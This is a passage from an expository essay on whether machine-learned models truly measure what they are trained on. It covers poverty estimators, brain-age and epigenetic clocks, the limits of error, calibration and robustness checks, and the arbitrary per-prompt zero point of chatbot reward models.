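$$m = 0.8\,y + 0.6\,u, \qquad q = 0.8\,y + 0.6\,v,$$

where $u$ is the part of the reading unrelated to the index and $v$ is the part of wealth that the index misses. Both have a variance of 1 and no correlation with $y$. Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives

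$$\operatorname{corr}(m,q) = 0.64 + 0.36\,\operatorname{corr}(u,v).$$

The last correlation can be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation between reading and wealth can be anything from 0.28 to 1. For general correlations $a$ and $b$, the limits are

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

| Reading and index | Index and quantity | Lowest possible, reading and quantity | If $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated | Highest possible |
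|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The second row uses the correlation from the phone study and an assumed 0.8 for the other link. The lowest values require $u$ and $v$ to be exact opposites, which is unlikely in real data, but a milder opposition is plausible. Suppose some subscribers have just lost their jobs. They still own the same things, so the index overstates their wealth and $v$ is negative. If they make more calls while looking for work, and the model treats frequent calls as a sign of wealth, the reading rises even though they have become poorer.

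The model could also be more accurate than its label. If people who lose their jobs call less to save money, the model may correctly rate them as poorer than the index does. In the example with two correlations of 0.8, the reading tracks wealth better than the label does once the correlation between $u$ and $v$ exceeds about 0.44. Mussgnug gives the example of a region where the survey's questions fit local life badly. A model that relies on satellite images and call records might capture poverty there better than the survey, but a test against the survey would count every improvement as an error. A developer who keeps reducing test error will remove such improvements along with the mistakes. To tell them apart, the developer would need evidence other than the index, such as records of what families spend on food.

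Mussgnug proposes treating these models as measuring instruments that a program has calibrated against a reference. People set a watch by atomic clocks, but they use it to tell the time, not to predict what an atomic clock would show. On this view, the developers of a poverty model share responsibility for showing that it measures poverty. That seems right, but calling the model an instrument does not supply any of the missing evidence. The watch is an easy case because physicists have already studied how atomic clocks relate to time.

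The problem also arises when the label is a questionnaire score, or a person's choice between two chatbot answers. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026) discusses software that infers employees' engagement at work from their emails and messages. Its promoters describe it as an objective replacement for questionnaires, but developers train such models on questionnaire scores. If employees exaggerate their enthusiasm on the questionnaire, the model may learn to recognise people who exaggerate. The employer collects a lot more of employees' private information and still relies on what they said about themselves.

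### Clocks trained on calendar age

Researchers on ageing train models to predict people's calendar age from brain scans or blood samples, usually in healthy people. This label has almost no error, but the researchers already know it. They subtract a person's actual age from the predicted age and treat the difference, the *age gap*, as a sign of how fast that person's brain or body is ageing. A 60-year-old with a predicted age of 66 has a gap of +6 years.

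*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) points out that calendar age has two roles in these models. During training, it is the known time since birth. Afterwards, researchers interpret the model's output as a hidden state of the body that genes, illness and surroundings can alter, although the training included no measurement of that state.

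If the model predicted everybody's age perfectly, every gap would be zero. It would give a healthy 60-year-old and a very ill one the same reading, and *Molecule-dynamic-based Aging Clock and Aging Roadmap Forecast with Sundial* (2025) calls such a clock meaningless. The problem arises well before predictions are perfect. Let $a$ be calendar age, $m$ the model's prediction, and $g = m - a$ the gap. The model's mean squared error is the average of $g^2$, so reducing it shrinks, on average, the gaps that doctors want to use. Each gap combines real differences between people of the same age with the model's mistakes. A lower test error could mean that the developer has removed mistakes, real differences, or some of both.

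An invented example shows how a model that predicts age more accurately can lose information about disease. A scan supplies two features, both expressed in years. The first equals a person's age plus random error with a standard deviation of 3 years, and disease does not affect it. The second equals age plus random error with a standard deviation of 6 years, and a certain disease raises it by 6 years. The two errors are independent, and the model's predicted age is a weighted average of the two features. Each person's gap is their predicted age minus their actual age. *Cohen's d* is the difference between the average gaps of patients and healthy people, divided by the standard deviation of the gaps.

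| Weight on the second feature | Typical error in predicting age | Extra gap in patients | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 years | 0 years | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 years | 3.0 years | 0.89 |
| 1 | 6.0 years | 6.0 years | 1.00 |

Training for accuracy gives the second feature a weight of 0.2, because it varies so much between people of the same age. Some of that variation makes it useful for detecting disease. But making the age estimate less accurate does not in itself improve detection. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 6 years to the readings in the second row would raise the age error to 6.6 years and lower Cohen's d to 0.18.

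### Less accurate models that detect disease better

Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025), in *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity*, found this pattern in brain scans from 46,381 participants in the UK Biobank. They trained three models on 27,538 people with no neurological or psychiatric diagnosis. One was a linear regression with about 1,400 parameters that used ready-made measurements, such as the volumes of brain regions. The other two were neural networks with 10 million and 46 million parameters that used the images themselves. They then compared the gaps between predicted and actual age in patients with those in healthy people matched for age, sex, education, income and other characteristics. The patients had depression, alcohol dependency, bipolar disorder, Parkinson's disease, epilepsy or sleep disorders.

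The networks predicted age more accurately, but the linear model gave the largest effect sizes (Cohen's d). When the researchers improved the networks' accuracy by giving them more training data, training them for longer or picking the most accurate of several runs, the effect size for depression fell. They saw similar patterns for most of the other conditions.

The linear model also had different inputs from the networks, so this comparison alone doesn't show that simplicity was the reason. In a second experiment, Schulz and colleagues kept the inputs fixed. They trained linear models on 5,000 people at a time and gradually increased the penalty on large weights beyond the level that predicted age best. Over part of the range, both the age error and the effect sizes for every condition rose. With a still stronger penalty, the effect sizes often fell again. The models that predicted age best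 relied on local features such as the volume of the pons, a part of the brainstem, while those that were better at detecting disease relied more on the total volume of grey matter, which many brain disorders reduce.

These results have limits. The matched sample for Parkinson's disease contained only 95 people, and the best penalty differed between conditions. Finding that penalty also requires patients' diagnoses, so a developer who tunes a model this way is no longer training it on calendar age alone.

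The wider literature suggests no reliable relation between accuracy and usefulness in either direction. *A systematic review of multimodal brain age studies* (Jirsaraie, Gorelik and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 models from ten studies. It defined usefulness as the strength of the correlation between the age gap and another characteristic, such as a diagnosis or a cognitive test score. The estimated relation between accuracy and usefulness was close to zero (standardised slope = −0.02, p = 0.73), although in one of the ten studies more accurate models were significantly less useful. Because the studies were few and differed greatly in their samples and methods, the review could have missed a modest relation in either direction. Seven of the other studies it examined had tested the usefulness of only their most accurate model, so they could not show whether a less accurate one would have been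 more useful.

A comparison of blood-based clocks also shows that the least accurate age predictor can be a poor measure of health. Mutz, Iniesta and Lewis (2024), in *Metabolomic age (MileAge) predicts health and life span*, trained 17 algorithms on 168 substances in the blood of 101,359 people. The average error ranged from 5.31 to 6.36 years, compared with 6.96 for guessing the average age for everyone. A rule-based regression with an error of about 5.4 years had the strongest links to frailty, illness and other signs of ageing, although it was not the most accurate algorithm. The least accurate algorithm belonged to a family whose readings had little relation to health. In that family, people with older readings even had longer telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that usually shorten with age.

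### Clocks trained on decline or death

Developers can also replace the label, as they have with *epigenetic clocks*, which estimate age from chemical marks called methyl groups at particular sites on the DNA. The best-known early clock uses 353 sites and has a typical error of 3.6 years across 51 tissues and cell types (Simpson and Chandra, 2021, *Epigenetic age prediction*). A regression selected the sites for how well they predict age together. *Aggregating Epigenetic Clocks to Study Human Capital Formation* (2025) reports the criticism that this may leave out sites that differ between two people of the same calendar age because one is ageing faster.

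Later work supported the criticism. Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues (2019), in *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues*, trained a clock on more than 13,000 samples and reduced its typical error to about two years. They found that as clocks predicted age more accurately, their readings became less closely related to the risk of death.

Second-generation clocks use death, or bodily measurements that predict it, as the label. Mavrommatis, Belsky and colleagues (2025), in *An unbiased comparison of 14 epigenetic clocks*, tested old and new clocks on 18,859 people in Scotland. They followed the participants' medical records for ten years and looked for links between each clock and 174 diseases, after adjusting for age, sex, weight, smoking, drinking, education and deprivation. The seven clocks trained on calendar age accounted for only nine of the 176 statistically significant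 links, and their effects were on average about half as large as those of GrimAge, which was trained on mortality.

These results suggest that calendar age is a poor label for a measure of health, but they are weaker evidence that the newer clocks measure ageing. GrimAge includes an estimate of how much a person has smoked, which may explain part of its strong link to lung disease. A clock trained to predict death should also be good at predicting fatal illnesses, whether or not ageing causes them. The practical gain can also be small. Mavrommatis and colleagues scored predictions of death by the chance that a person who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. Ordinary risk factors alone scored 0.851, and adding the best clock raised this to 0.865. *Traditional Disease Risk Factors Outperform Epigenetic Clocks* reaches the conclusion in its title for a middle-aged group followed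 for seven to nine years.

Another approach uses decline as the label. In *DunedinPACNI estimates the longitudinal Pace of Aging from a single brain image* (2025), Whitman, Elliott and colleagues trained a model to predict a rate of decline, called the Pace of Aging, from brain scans of 860 participants at age 45. They were part of a study of people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Researchers had measured 19 indicators of the heart, lungs, kidneys, teeth and other parts of the body at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45, and averaged the changes to get each person's rate. Everyone was scanned at the same age, so the model could not use signs of calendar age.

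In people left out of training, the readings had an average correlation of 0.42 with the Pace of Aging. Brain-age models often predict their label much better than that. One early model of children and adolescents explained more than 92% of the variation in age, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.96. But when Whitman and colleagues applied both kinds of model to other groups, the new readings had links to clinical outcomes that were similar to or stronger than those of the brain-age gap. People with faster readings also later lost more volume in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. How accurately two models predict different labels cannot show which one measures ageing better.

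Calendar age does have practical advantages as a training label. *Refining epigenetic prediction of chronological and biological age* had data on 24,674 people to train its age predictor, but only 1,214 deaths to train its survival predictor. The Dunedin researchers needed two decades to collect their label.

### Whether the age gap measures anything definite

All these comparisons have to use disease, death or decline to judge a measure of ageing because, as Mavrommatis and colleagues acknowledge, biological ageing has no gold standard. Without a definition, researchers often cannot tell whether a surprising reading is a discovery or an error.

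Simpson and Chandra describe several such readings. The best-known early clock gave blood cells from people over 100 an age 8.6 years below the donors' actual age. This could mean that people who age slowly live longer, or it could be shrinkage. Children with Hutchinson-Gilford progeria, a rare disease that resembles very rapid ageing, showed no acceleration on the same clock but modest acceleration on a later clock for skin and blood. That difference is a reason to prefer the later clock only for someone who believes that progeria is accelerated ageing and doesn't just look like it.

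The brain-age gap could reflect at least three things: a brain that has been small since birth, unusually fast loss of brain tissue, or past damage from a disease. A single scan can show the same gap in all three cases. *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?* found no evidence that the type of network or its starting weights changed what the gap represented. It also cites an argument by Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues that birth weight and genes affect the gap more than actual change in the brain over time, which would mean that many people with large gaps are not ageing quickly.

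A doctor may reasonably accept a gap that helps detect dementia, whatever else it represents. The target quantity is then the presence or risk of dementia, and the gap has to be judged against models trained directly on diagnoses, regardless of its name.

Some newer clocks avoid part of the vagueness by defining their output. *TGAge* (2026) predicts a person's risk of death and converts it into an age with the Gompertz law, under which the adult death rate rises exponentially with age:

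$$h(a) = \alpha e^{\beta a}, \qquad a^{*} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{h}{\alpha}.$$

Here $h$ is the person's risk and $a^{*}$ is the age at which that risk is typical. If the risk doubles every eight years, a 70-year-old with twice the usual risk for that age gets a reading of 78. The reading is a definite quantity that researchers can check by counting deaths in groups with the same reading. But it describes the risk of death, which also depends on smoking and medical care.

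### If the procedure defines the quantity

All of this assumes that poverty or ageing is something beyond the procedure that produced the label. *Operationalists* reject that assumption. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who gave the view its classic form in 1927, held that a concept like length means the operations people use to measure it. On this view, if "wealth" means the score from eight survey questions, a model that reproduces the score measures wealth, and there is no second link to check. In the equations above, the correlation between index and quantity becomes 1, so the correlation between reading and quantity is the one the developer has already calculated.

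This position forces researchers to state exactly what they mean, and it rules out appeals to a hidden quantity that nobody can observe. In some cases it is plainly correct. If the law grants a benefit to every household with an index below 30, an official deciding who qualifies needs only the index. Police estimating an unknown person's age from blood at a crime scene need calendar age, so an epigenetic clock that predicted it perfectly would be ideal for them, though it would be useless to a doctor.

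Taken strictly, however, operationalism has consequences that few users of learned instruments would accept. The Rwandan phone survey and the government survey used different procedures, so they would define two different kinds of wealth. Their agreement would then be a correlation between two quantities and could not confirm that either survey measured wealth correctly. The badly ventilated station thermometer could never give a wrong reading, because its own procedure would define "temperature", and metrologists would have no reason to correct a caesium clock.

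Operationalism also does little to support treating the age gap as a measurement. The reference procedure for an age-trained clock is looking up a date of birth, and by that standard every gap is an error. A defender could instead define brain age as whatever a particular model outputs, but then the model is correct by definition and a retrained version measures something else. Operationalism suits the Pace of Aging better, because Whitman and colleagues can cite 19 measurements and a rule for combining them. An operationalist can accept the combined result as the quantity and judge estimates from brain scans by how well they reproduce it.

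Even if the training label defines the quantity, the model's estimates have to match that label wherever people use the model. In a follow-up study of phone records and wealth, Blumenstock (2018) found that the models were fairly brittle and that a model trained in one country could not estimate people's characteristics in another. Someone who defines wealth entirely by the survey index would therefore still get wrong estimates from that model in the other country.

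## Why test error, calibration and robustness checks can miss the difference

Three routine checks might catch such a failure before anyone relies on a model. Developers measure the model's error on held-out cases, its statistical calibration, and its robustness, which is how well it performs when someone alters its inputs. Each check compares one model's readings with the labels. Two models can get identical results on all three checks and still give different readings for the same case.

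A very small example is enough to verify this. Let the quantity be

$$z = x_1 + x_2,$$

where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Model A reports $x_1$ and model B reports $x_2$. There are only four possible cases, all equally likely.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $z$ | A | B | Error of A | Error of B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
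| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every error is 1 or −1, so both models have an MSE of 1. Yet their readings differ by 2 in half of all cases.

### What each check computes

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish the *empirical error*, which a developer calculates from $n$ test cases, from the *expected error*, which is the average over unlimited new cases from the same source:

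$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

Here $\ell$ is the score for one case, such as the squared error. The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test cases played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough. In the example, a developer could meet all three conditions and still not be able to tell A from B, because their expected errors are also equal.

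A developer would see the difference between A and B in the test data by comparing their errors case by case. A's error is $-x_2$ and B's is $-x_1$, so in half of the cases one model is too high while the other is too low. Mean squared error doesn't show this, because squaring removes the signs and averaging removes the link between each error and its case.

To check calibration, a developer collects all the cases in which a model gave a certain reading and checks whether their labels average to that reading. Model A gives a reading of 1 in two cases, whose true values, 2 and 0, average to 1. Its reading of −1 is also correct on average, and so are B's readings.

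Many other models would pass the calibration check. A reading is calibrated if it is the average value of the quantity given some part of the observation, however small that part is. A model that ignores both inputs and always shows 0 is calibrated, and so is a model that shows $z$ exactly. Another version of the check counts how often an interval around the reading contains the label. If the intervals have a fixed width, the result depends only on how large the errors are, so two models with the same distribution of errors get the same score even if they err on different cases.

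For robustness, a common method is to add random noise to the inputs and see how fast the error grows. If the noise on each input is independent and has variance $s^2$, the MSE of A and of B rises from 1 to $1+s^2$. For any linear model with weights $w_j$, the expected result is

$$\text{MSE}(s) = \text{MSE}(0) + s^2\sum_j w_j^2.$$

The curve depends on the sum of the squared weights, not on which inputs have them. Adding noise to one input at a time would distinguish the models, since noise in $x_1$ alone makes A worse and doesn't affect B.

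Developers also test robustness on data from another setting. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal there, both models still have an MSE of 1, and their predictions now always agree. If the inputs are always opposite, both again have an MSE of 1, but their predictions always differ by 2. Both models would lose their calibration in the same way in these settings, so none of the checks would distinguish them.

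Good results on one check also do not imply good results on another. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, funded a Stanford project that evaluated more than 500 image models on recognising animals, classifying cancer and identifying land use. The researchers measured five qualities: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, detection of unfamiliar kinds of data, calibration, and resistance to deliberately altered images. They did not include agreement between models. Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five. The main exception was starting from a network already trained on a loosely related task, which improved the overall reliability score by more than 10% but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data. Qualities that nobody measures, such as performance in real use, might therefore not improve when the measured ones do.

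The four-case example is limited because A and B, though equally accurate, are far from the best possible model, which would add the two inputs and be exact. Their disagreement shows that each lacks information the other has. When A shows 1, $z$ could be 0 or 2, and when B shows −1, $z$ could be −2 or 0. Both uncertainty statements are correct, but only 0 is consistent with both. The two roof sensors that matched all spring were a harder case, because combining them would not have improved the spring readings.

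### Measurement stability

The measurement stability that Žliobaitė proposes is a property of the whole set of models that a learning procedure would accept, so no check on a single model can establish it. Leaving out the notation for how each model selects its inputs, the measurement is stable if any two models $f$ and $g$ from that set satisfy

$$f(o,c)\approx g(o,c)$$

for every possible observation $o$ and every context $c$ in which the quantity keeps its meaning.

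The models can use different parts of the observation as long as their readings agree. Using the roof box in winter instead of spring changes the context, but the quantity is still air temperature. Pointing its sensors at the roof tiles would change the quantity to surface temperature, and the definition does not require readings to agree across that change.

A robustness check tests whether one model gives similar readings under many perturbations, $m(x)\approx m(x+\delta)$, whereas measurement stability requires many models to give similar readings for the same observation. In the example, A and B fail this requirement on the single observation $(1,-1)$. The definition covers every pair of models and every observation, so one clear failure refutes stability, but agreement among a few models cannot prove it. Žliobaitė leaves open how to obtain statistical guarantees.

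The symbol $\approx$ means that readings are equivalent under the permitted transformations of the scale. A Celsius thermometer can therefore agree with a Fahrenheit one, because a straight-line formula converts one to the other. Read literally, the definition would also accept two boxes that both display degrees Celsius when one shows only 80% as much variation as the other. The comparison must require the same unit from both models, or it will miss the kind of error that shrinkage produces.

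The definition also states no allowance for uncertainty. The errors of A and B are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, so correct margins of error would predict a typical difference of $\sqrt{2}$, which is the root-mean-square difference in the table. Two thermometers, each accurate to about a degree, would disagree by about as much, and a user who knew their margins would not be surprised. A practical test would have to check whether models disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow, or in a pattern that those uncertainties do not explain.

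Stability does not imply accuracy, because a procedure whose models always output 15 °C is perfectly stable. Žliobaitė accepts this and presents stability as a requirement for measurement in addition to accuracy, calibration and robustness.

### Two learned thermometers

To show that the problem occurs with real sensors, Žliobaitė trained two models to infer temperature from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Air Quality* (2016) data. The data came from a device with five metal-oxide gas sensors that stood at road level in a polluted Italian city. The file contains hourly averages from March 2004 to February 2005, along with temperature, relative humidity and absolute humidity. Each sensor also responds to gases other than its nominal target, and the responses drifted over the year.

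Both models were linear regressions that used the two humidity columns. Model A also used the sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, while model B used those for non-methane hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė trained them on the first 60% of the rows in time order, skipped the next 20%, and tested them on the last 20%. The gap was meant to produce a natural distribution shift, because the sensors' behaviour changes over time but the meaning of temperature does not.

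The results appear in four panels, and the text gives no numerical values for the errors. The first panel shows each model's MSE on the training and test rows. The models had similar errors in both periods, so an engineer would have considered them interchangeable.

For the calibration panel, Žliobaitė placed an interval around each test reading, assuming that errors were normally distributed with the same spread as in training. The panel compares the intervals' intended coverage, from 10% to 90%, with the share of test temperatures that fell inside them. The match was imperfect but reasonable for both models, with no consistent difference between the two models.

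The robustness panel shows the two models' MSE as random noise in the inputs increases from zero to one standard deviation. Both errors rose smoothly and at similar rates. Because the models are linear and every input received noise, the curves can differ only because of the models' errors before noise was added and the sums of their squared weights, as in the formula above.

The fourth panel plots the difference between the two readings against the recorded temperature for every test row. Both the size and the direction of the difference change with temperature. If the disagreement were only noise, the points would scatter evenly around zero at every temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that the two models implement different measurement functions, and that neither model's outputs count as measurements of temperature.

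### How many rows the experiment used

Before training, the published code deletes every row with a missing value in any column. One column, which neither model uses, holds a reference analyser's measurements of non-methane hydrocarbons. It has values in only 914 of 9,357 rows, according to Calvin University's *Time Series Modeling and EDA*, a course notebook on the same data.

In *Analyzing the Interplay Between Meteorological Factors and Urban Air Quality*, Ren (2023) removed missing values from the same file in the same way and had 827 rows left, so the split gives 496 rows for training, 165 for the gap and 166 for testing.

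The test rows amount to about a week of hourly readings from a year-long record. The gap also contains about a week of readings, though it could span more calendar time if many deleted hours fall within it. Temperature changes little from one hour to the next, so 166 rows provide much less evidence than 166 independent measurements would. A few warm afternoons with unusual pollution could produce much of a trend. Deleting only the rows with missing values in the columns the models use would have left 8,991 rows, enough to test both models in every season.

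### A thermometer among the inputs

The two humidity columns also cause a more basic problem. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air as a percentage of the most the air can hold at that temperature. That maximum rises with temperature in a known way, so anyone who knows both the relative humidity and the actual amount of vapour can calculate the temperature.

The repository gives no unit for absolute humidity, but the values in the file match the pressure of the water vapour in kilopascals. With a standard formula for the maximum pressure, the relation is

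$$AH \approx \frac{RH}{100}\times 0.6112\,\exp\!\left(\frac{17.62\,T}{243.12+T}\right),$$

where $AH$ is absolute humidity, $RH$ is relative humidity in per cent and $T$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius. Solving for the temperature gives

$$T \approx \frac{243.12\,L}{17.62-L}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{100\,AH}{0.6112\,RH}.$$

The table applies this to the first five rows of the file.

| Relative humidity (%) | Absolute humidity | Recorded temperature (°C) | Calculated temperature (°C) |
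|---|---|---|---|
| 48.9 | 0.7578 | 13.6 | 13.55 |
| 47.7 | 0.7255 | 13.3 | 13.27 |
| 54.0 | 0.7502 | 11.9 | 11.88 |
| 60.0 | 0.7867 | 11.0 | 11.01 |
| 59.6 | 0.7888 | 11.2 | 11.15 |

All five calculated temperatures are within 0.1 °C of the recorded ones. Whoever prepared the file may well have calculated the absolute humidity from a thermometer's readings. If so, both models received the label indirectly through their inputs, much as the liver-score model did through bilirubin.

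Even a straight-line formula can use most of this information. On the 827 rows, Ren found a correlation of −0.770 between temperature and relative humidity, 0.160 between temperature and absolute humidity, and 0.476 between the two humidities. The share of temperature variance that a linear regression on both humidities explains is therefore

$$R^2 = \frac{(-0.770)^2 + 0.160^2 - 2(-0.770)(0.160)(0.476)}{1-0.476^2} \approx 0.95.$$

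On those rows, the gas sensors could account for at most the remaining 5%. Much of that 5% is probably there because the true relation is curved and the models are linear. The two models use different gas sensors to compensate for the same missing curve, and they may disagree because one set compensates better at high temperatures. An engineer could avoid this by putting the two humidities into the formula above. Both models would then start from the same nearly exact reading, and the gas sensors would have very little left to correct.

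So the experiment has the same limitation as the four-case example. Its two models disagree, but a model that made better use of the available inputs would have been more accurate than either.

### When shrinkage alone produces the pattern

Shrinkage can also make a disagreement between models depend on temperature, and it is a simpler explanation than two different measurement functions, so the fourth panel is not strong evidence of the latter. For example, suppose the exact model shows $x_1+x_2$ and model A shows $x_1$. Both are calibrated, and their difference is $x_2$, which averages 1 when $z$ is 2, 0 when $z$ is 0, and −1 when $z$ is −2. The average disagreement is proportional to $z$ even though one of the models is perfect.

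For least squares, the slope of the readings against the true values equals $R^2$ on the training data. If the average readings follow straight lines, the average disagreement between models A and B at a true temperature $q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[A-B\mid q] = (R_A^2-R_B^2)(q-\mu) = \frac{\text{MSE}_B-\text{MSE}_A}{\operatorname{Var}(q)}\,(q-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean training temperature. Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the two models have MSEs of 1 and 2. On days 10 degrees above the mean, the more accurate model reads 0.4 degrees higher on average, with no drift in the sensors and no change of season.

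On the training rows, the gap between the bars in the first panel determines the straight-line trend that a plot like the fourth would show. The equation need not hold on later rows, where drifting sensors could add to the trend or reverse it. Žliobaitė describes the two errors as comparable, which does not mean equal, and does not separate the disagreement due to shrinkage from the rest. One could separate them by applying Pettersson and colleagues' linear correction to each model, using a separate set of cases, and then plotting the remaining disagreement.

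The absence of a trend would not have ruled out a problem with the models either. Models A and B in the four-case example have equal errors, and the differences between their readings average to zero at every value of $z$. A plot of that average would be flat, even though the individual readings differ by 2 whenever $z$ is 0.

### One procedure or two instruments

Žliobaitė treats both thermometers as products of one learning process. The paper defines acceptable models as those that follow the same stated training protocol and differ only in things that predictive validation does not settle. Whether the two thermometers qualify depends on how a developer writes the protocol. If it lists the inputs, each thermometer belongs to a different procedure. Each procedure is stable in the sense that retraining on the same rows would give the same formula, because a linear regression has a single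 best solution unless some inputs duplicate others. All of the disagreement between the thermometers therefore comes from the choice of sensors.

A developer can therefore make the same procedure look stable or unstable by describing it more narrowly or more broadly. This makes the definition hard to apply, but a narrow description is not always the right one. In the polygenic scores that D'Amour and colleagues studied, the developers chose arbitrarily among nearly interchangeable genetic variants, and that choice would have changed the scores of people in another population. Makers of cheap sensor boxes might likewise choose different components and all sell the result as a thermometer. Buyers would still expect the boxes to agree, as they expect mercury and electrical resistance thermometers to agree even though the two work in entirely different ways. The experiment makes sense as a comparison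 of two such boxes, but it is weaker evidence that a single training procedure leaves the reading undetermined.

According to Žliobaitė, when two acceptable models disagree, the framework gives no grounds for calling one valid and the other invalid. For temperature, a real thermometer can provide those grounds, and the experiment has its readings. The fourth panel shows the difference between the two models' errors, which anyone with the data could plot separately. Suppose model A stayed within half a degree of the thermometer in all weather and model B read two degrees too low on hot days. An engineer would keep A and discard B, and nobody would conclude that air temperature was ill-defined. Žliobaitė also writes that the quantity remains well defined and only the learned mapping is undetermined, which seems the better description.

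Disagreement between models is harder to resolve when people have only the models' readings to go by. This is true of brain age, which no trusted instrument measures, and of any learned thermometer after the engineer has removed the reference.

The four-case example proves, without any data, that the usual versions of the three checks cannot distinguish two models whose errors are equally large but fall on different cases. The experiment illustrates this with real sensor data, on which models with similar scores diverged systematically. It does not establish that gas and humidity readings are not enough to determine temperature, or that a change of season caused the divergence.

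Žliobaitė recommends that developers train several acceptable models, report how much they disagree alongside their error, and prefer models that agree more, even if they are slightly less accurate. But strong regularisation pulls every model's readings towards the training mean, and therefore towards each other, so a developer who selects for agreement may choose the model with the most compressed scale. Comparing disagreement after correcting the slopes would reduce this risk. Where models remain unstable, Žliobaitė suggests treating their outputs as predictive proxies, which can still be useful for ranking cases or supporting decisions.

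### Going beyond a held-out score

Freiesleben and Zezulka examine how far a test score can support broader conclusions. They treat a benchmark, a public test for comparing models, as an instrument for measuring their performance. Unlike Borsboom, who makes validity a property of the instrument, they make it a property of a particular interpretation of a score. A researcher should state the intended conclusion, list the assumptions it requires, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

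They sort the assumptions into five kinds. The table applies these to the roof box.

| Conclusion about the box | What the engineer must assume | Kind of validity |
|---|---|---|
| It will have a similar error on new days like the test days | The test days played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough | Internal |
| Its error will be similar in winter or on another roof | Performance holds up under those changes, and other measures of error give a similar picture | External |
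| The score shows how well it measures air temperature | The labels, the range of test days and the error measure adequately represent that task | Content |
| It is good enough for frost warnings | The score reflects the costs of missed frosts and false alarms, and the test resembles the actual use | Consequential |
| Nobody could infer the temperature more accurately | Developers have tried sufficiently varied models and recorded all the relevant inputs | Auxiliary |

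Even the internal conditions are hard to meet with weather data, because a warm hour usually follows another warm hour. WeatherBench, a weather forecasting benchmark, therefore splits its data by time and replaces its test year annually. Žliobaitė also split by time to avoid testing a model on hours next to its training hours, but the rows within the short test period still resemble each other.

Evidence from image classification suggests that rankings of models carry over to new data better than their error rates do. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original collection method, the models' accuracy was about 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. A stable ranking is enough to show that a new method is better than an old one. It is less useful for measurement, because someone using a thermometer, for example, needs to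 know how many degrees the reading could be off.

A model can also score well while making errors that matter for a decision. GraphCast, a neural network, was the first machine-learning model to beat a leading conventional forecasting system on several of WeatherBench's main measures. At longer ranges, its forecasts are often blurred, as if it were averaging over several possible outcomes. Such averaging makes extremes look milder, which is a problem for an agency that needs to predict them to issue storm warnings.

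The auxiliary assumptions matter when every model does poorly. In the Fragile Families Challenge, even the best models were bad at predicting events in young people's lives, and some asked whether such events are unpredictable in principle. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that the sample may have been too small, or that nobody had recorded the factors that matter. In the four-case example, adding the readings of models A and B gives $z$ exactly, but someone who saw only these two models, each with an MSE of 1, could likewise conclude that nobody can predict $z$ any better.

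## Reward models, judge models and probes as instruments

In the four-case example, anyone can check the two models against $z$, but chatbot developers have no trusted measure of answer quality to check against. They estimate it with learned instruments, and use the readings to compare chatbots and train new ones. A *reward model* learns from people's choices between answers to give each answer a score. A *judge model* is a language model prompted to grade answers. A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text.

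### A scale with no common zero

To train a reward model, developers show people a prompt $x$ with two answers and record which one they prefer. The target quantity is how good an answer is, and the reference label is the recorded choice. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

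$$p(y_2 \text{ preferred}\mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

If the model scores two answers 3 and 1, it predicts that people will prefer the first 88% of the time. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice.

Now add to every score a number $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

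$$[r(x,y_2)+C(x)]-[r(x,y_1)+C(x)] = r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1).$$

Scores of 13 and 11 also predict 88%. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. The labels therefore determine the score differences between answers to one prompt, but the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. As a result, a rule such as "show a human any answer that scores below 2" has no fixed meaning across prompts.

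Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, faced this problem when they wanted to take the median score of several reward models, because each model could have its own $C(x)$. They added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. This gives the models a common convention for $C(x)$, but it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones would both centre near zero.

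### Selecting answers by their score

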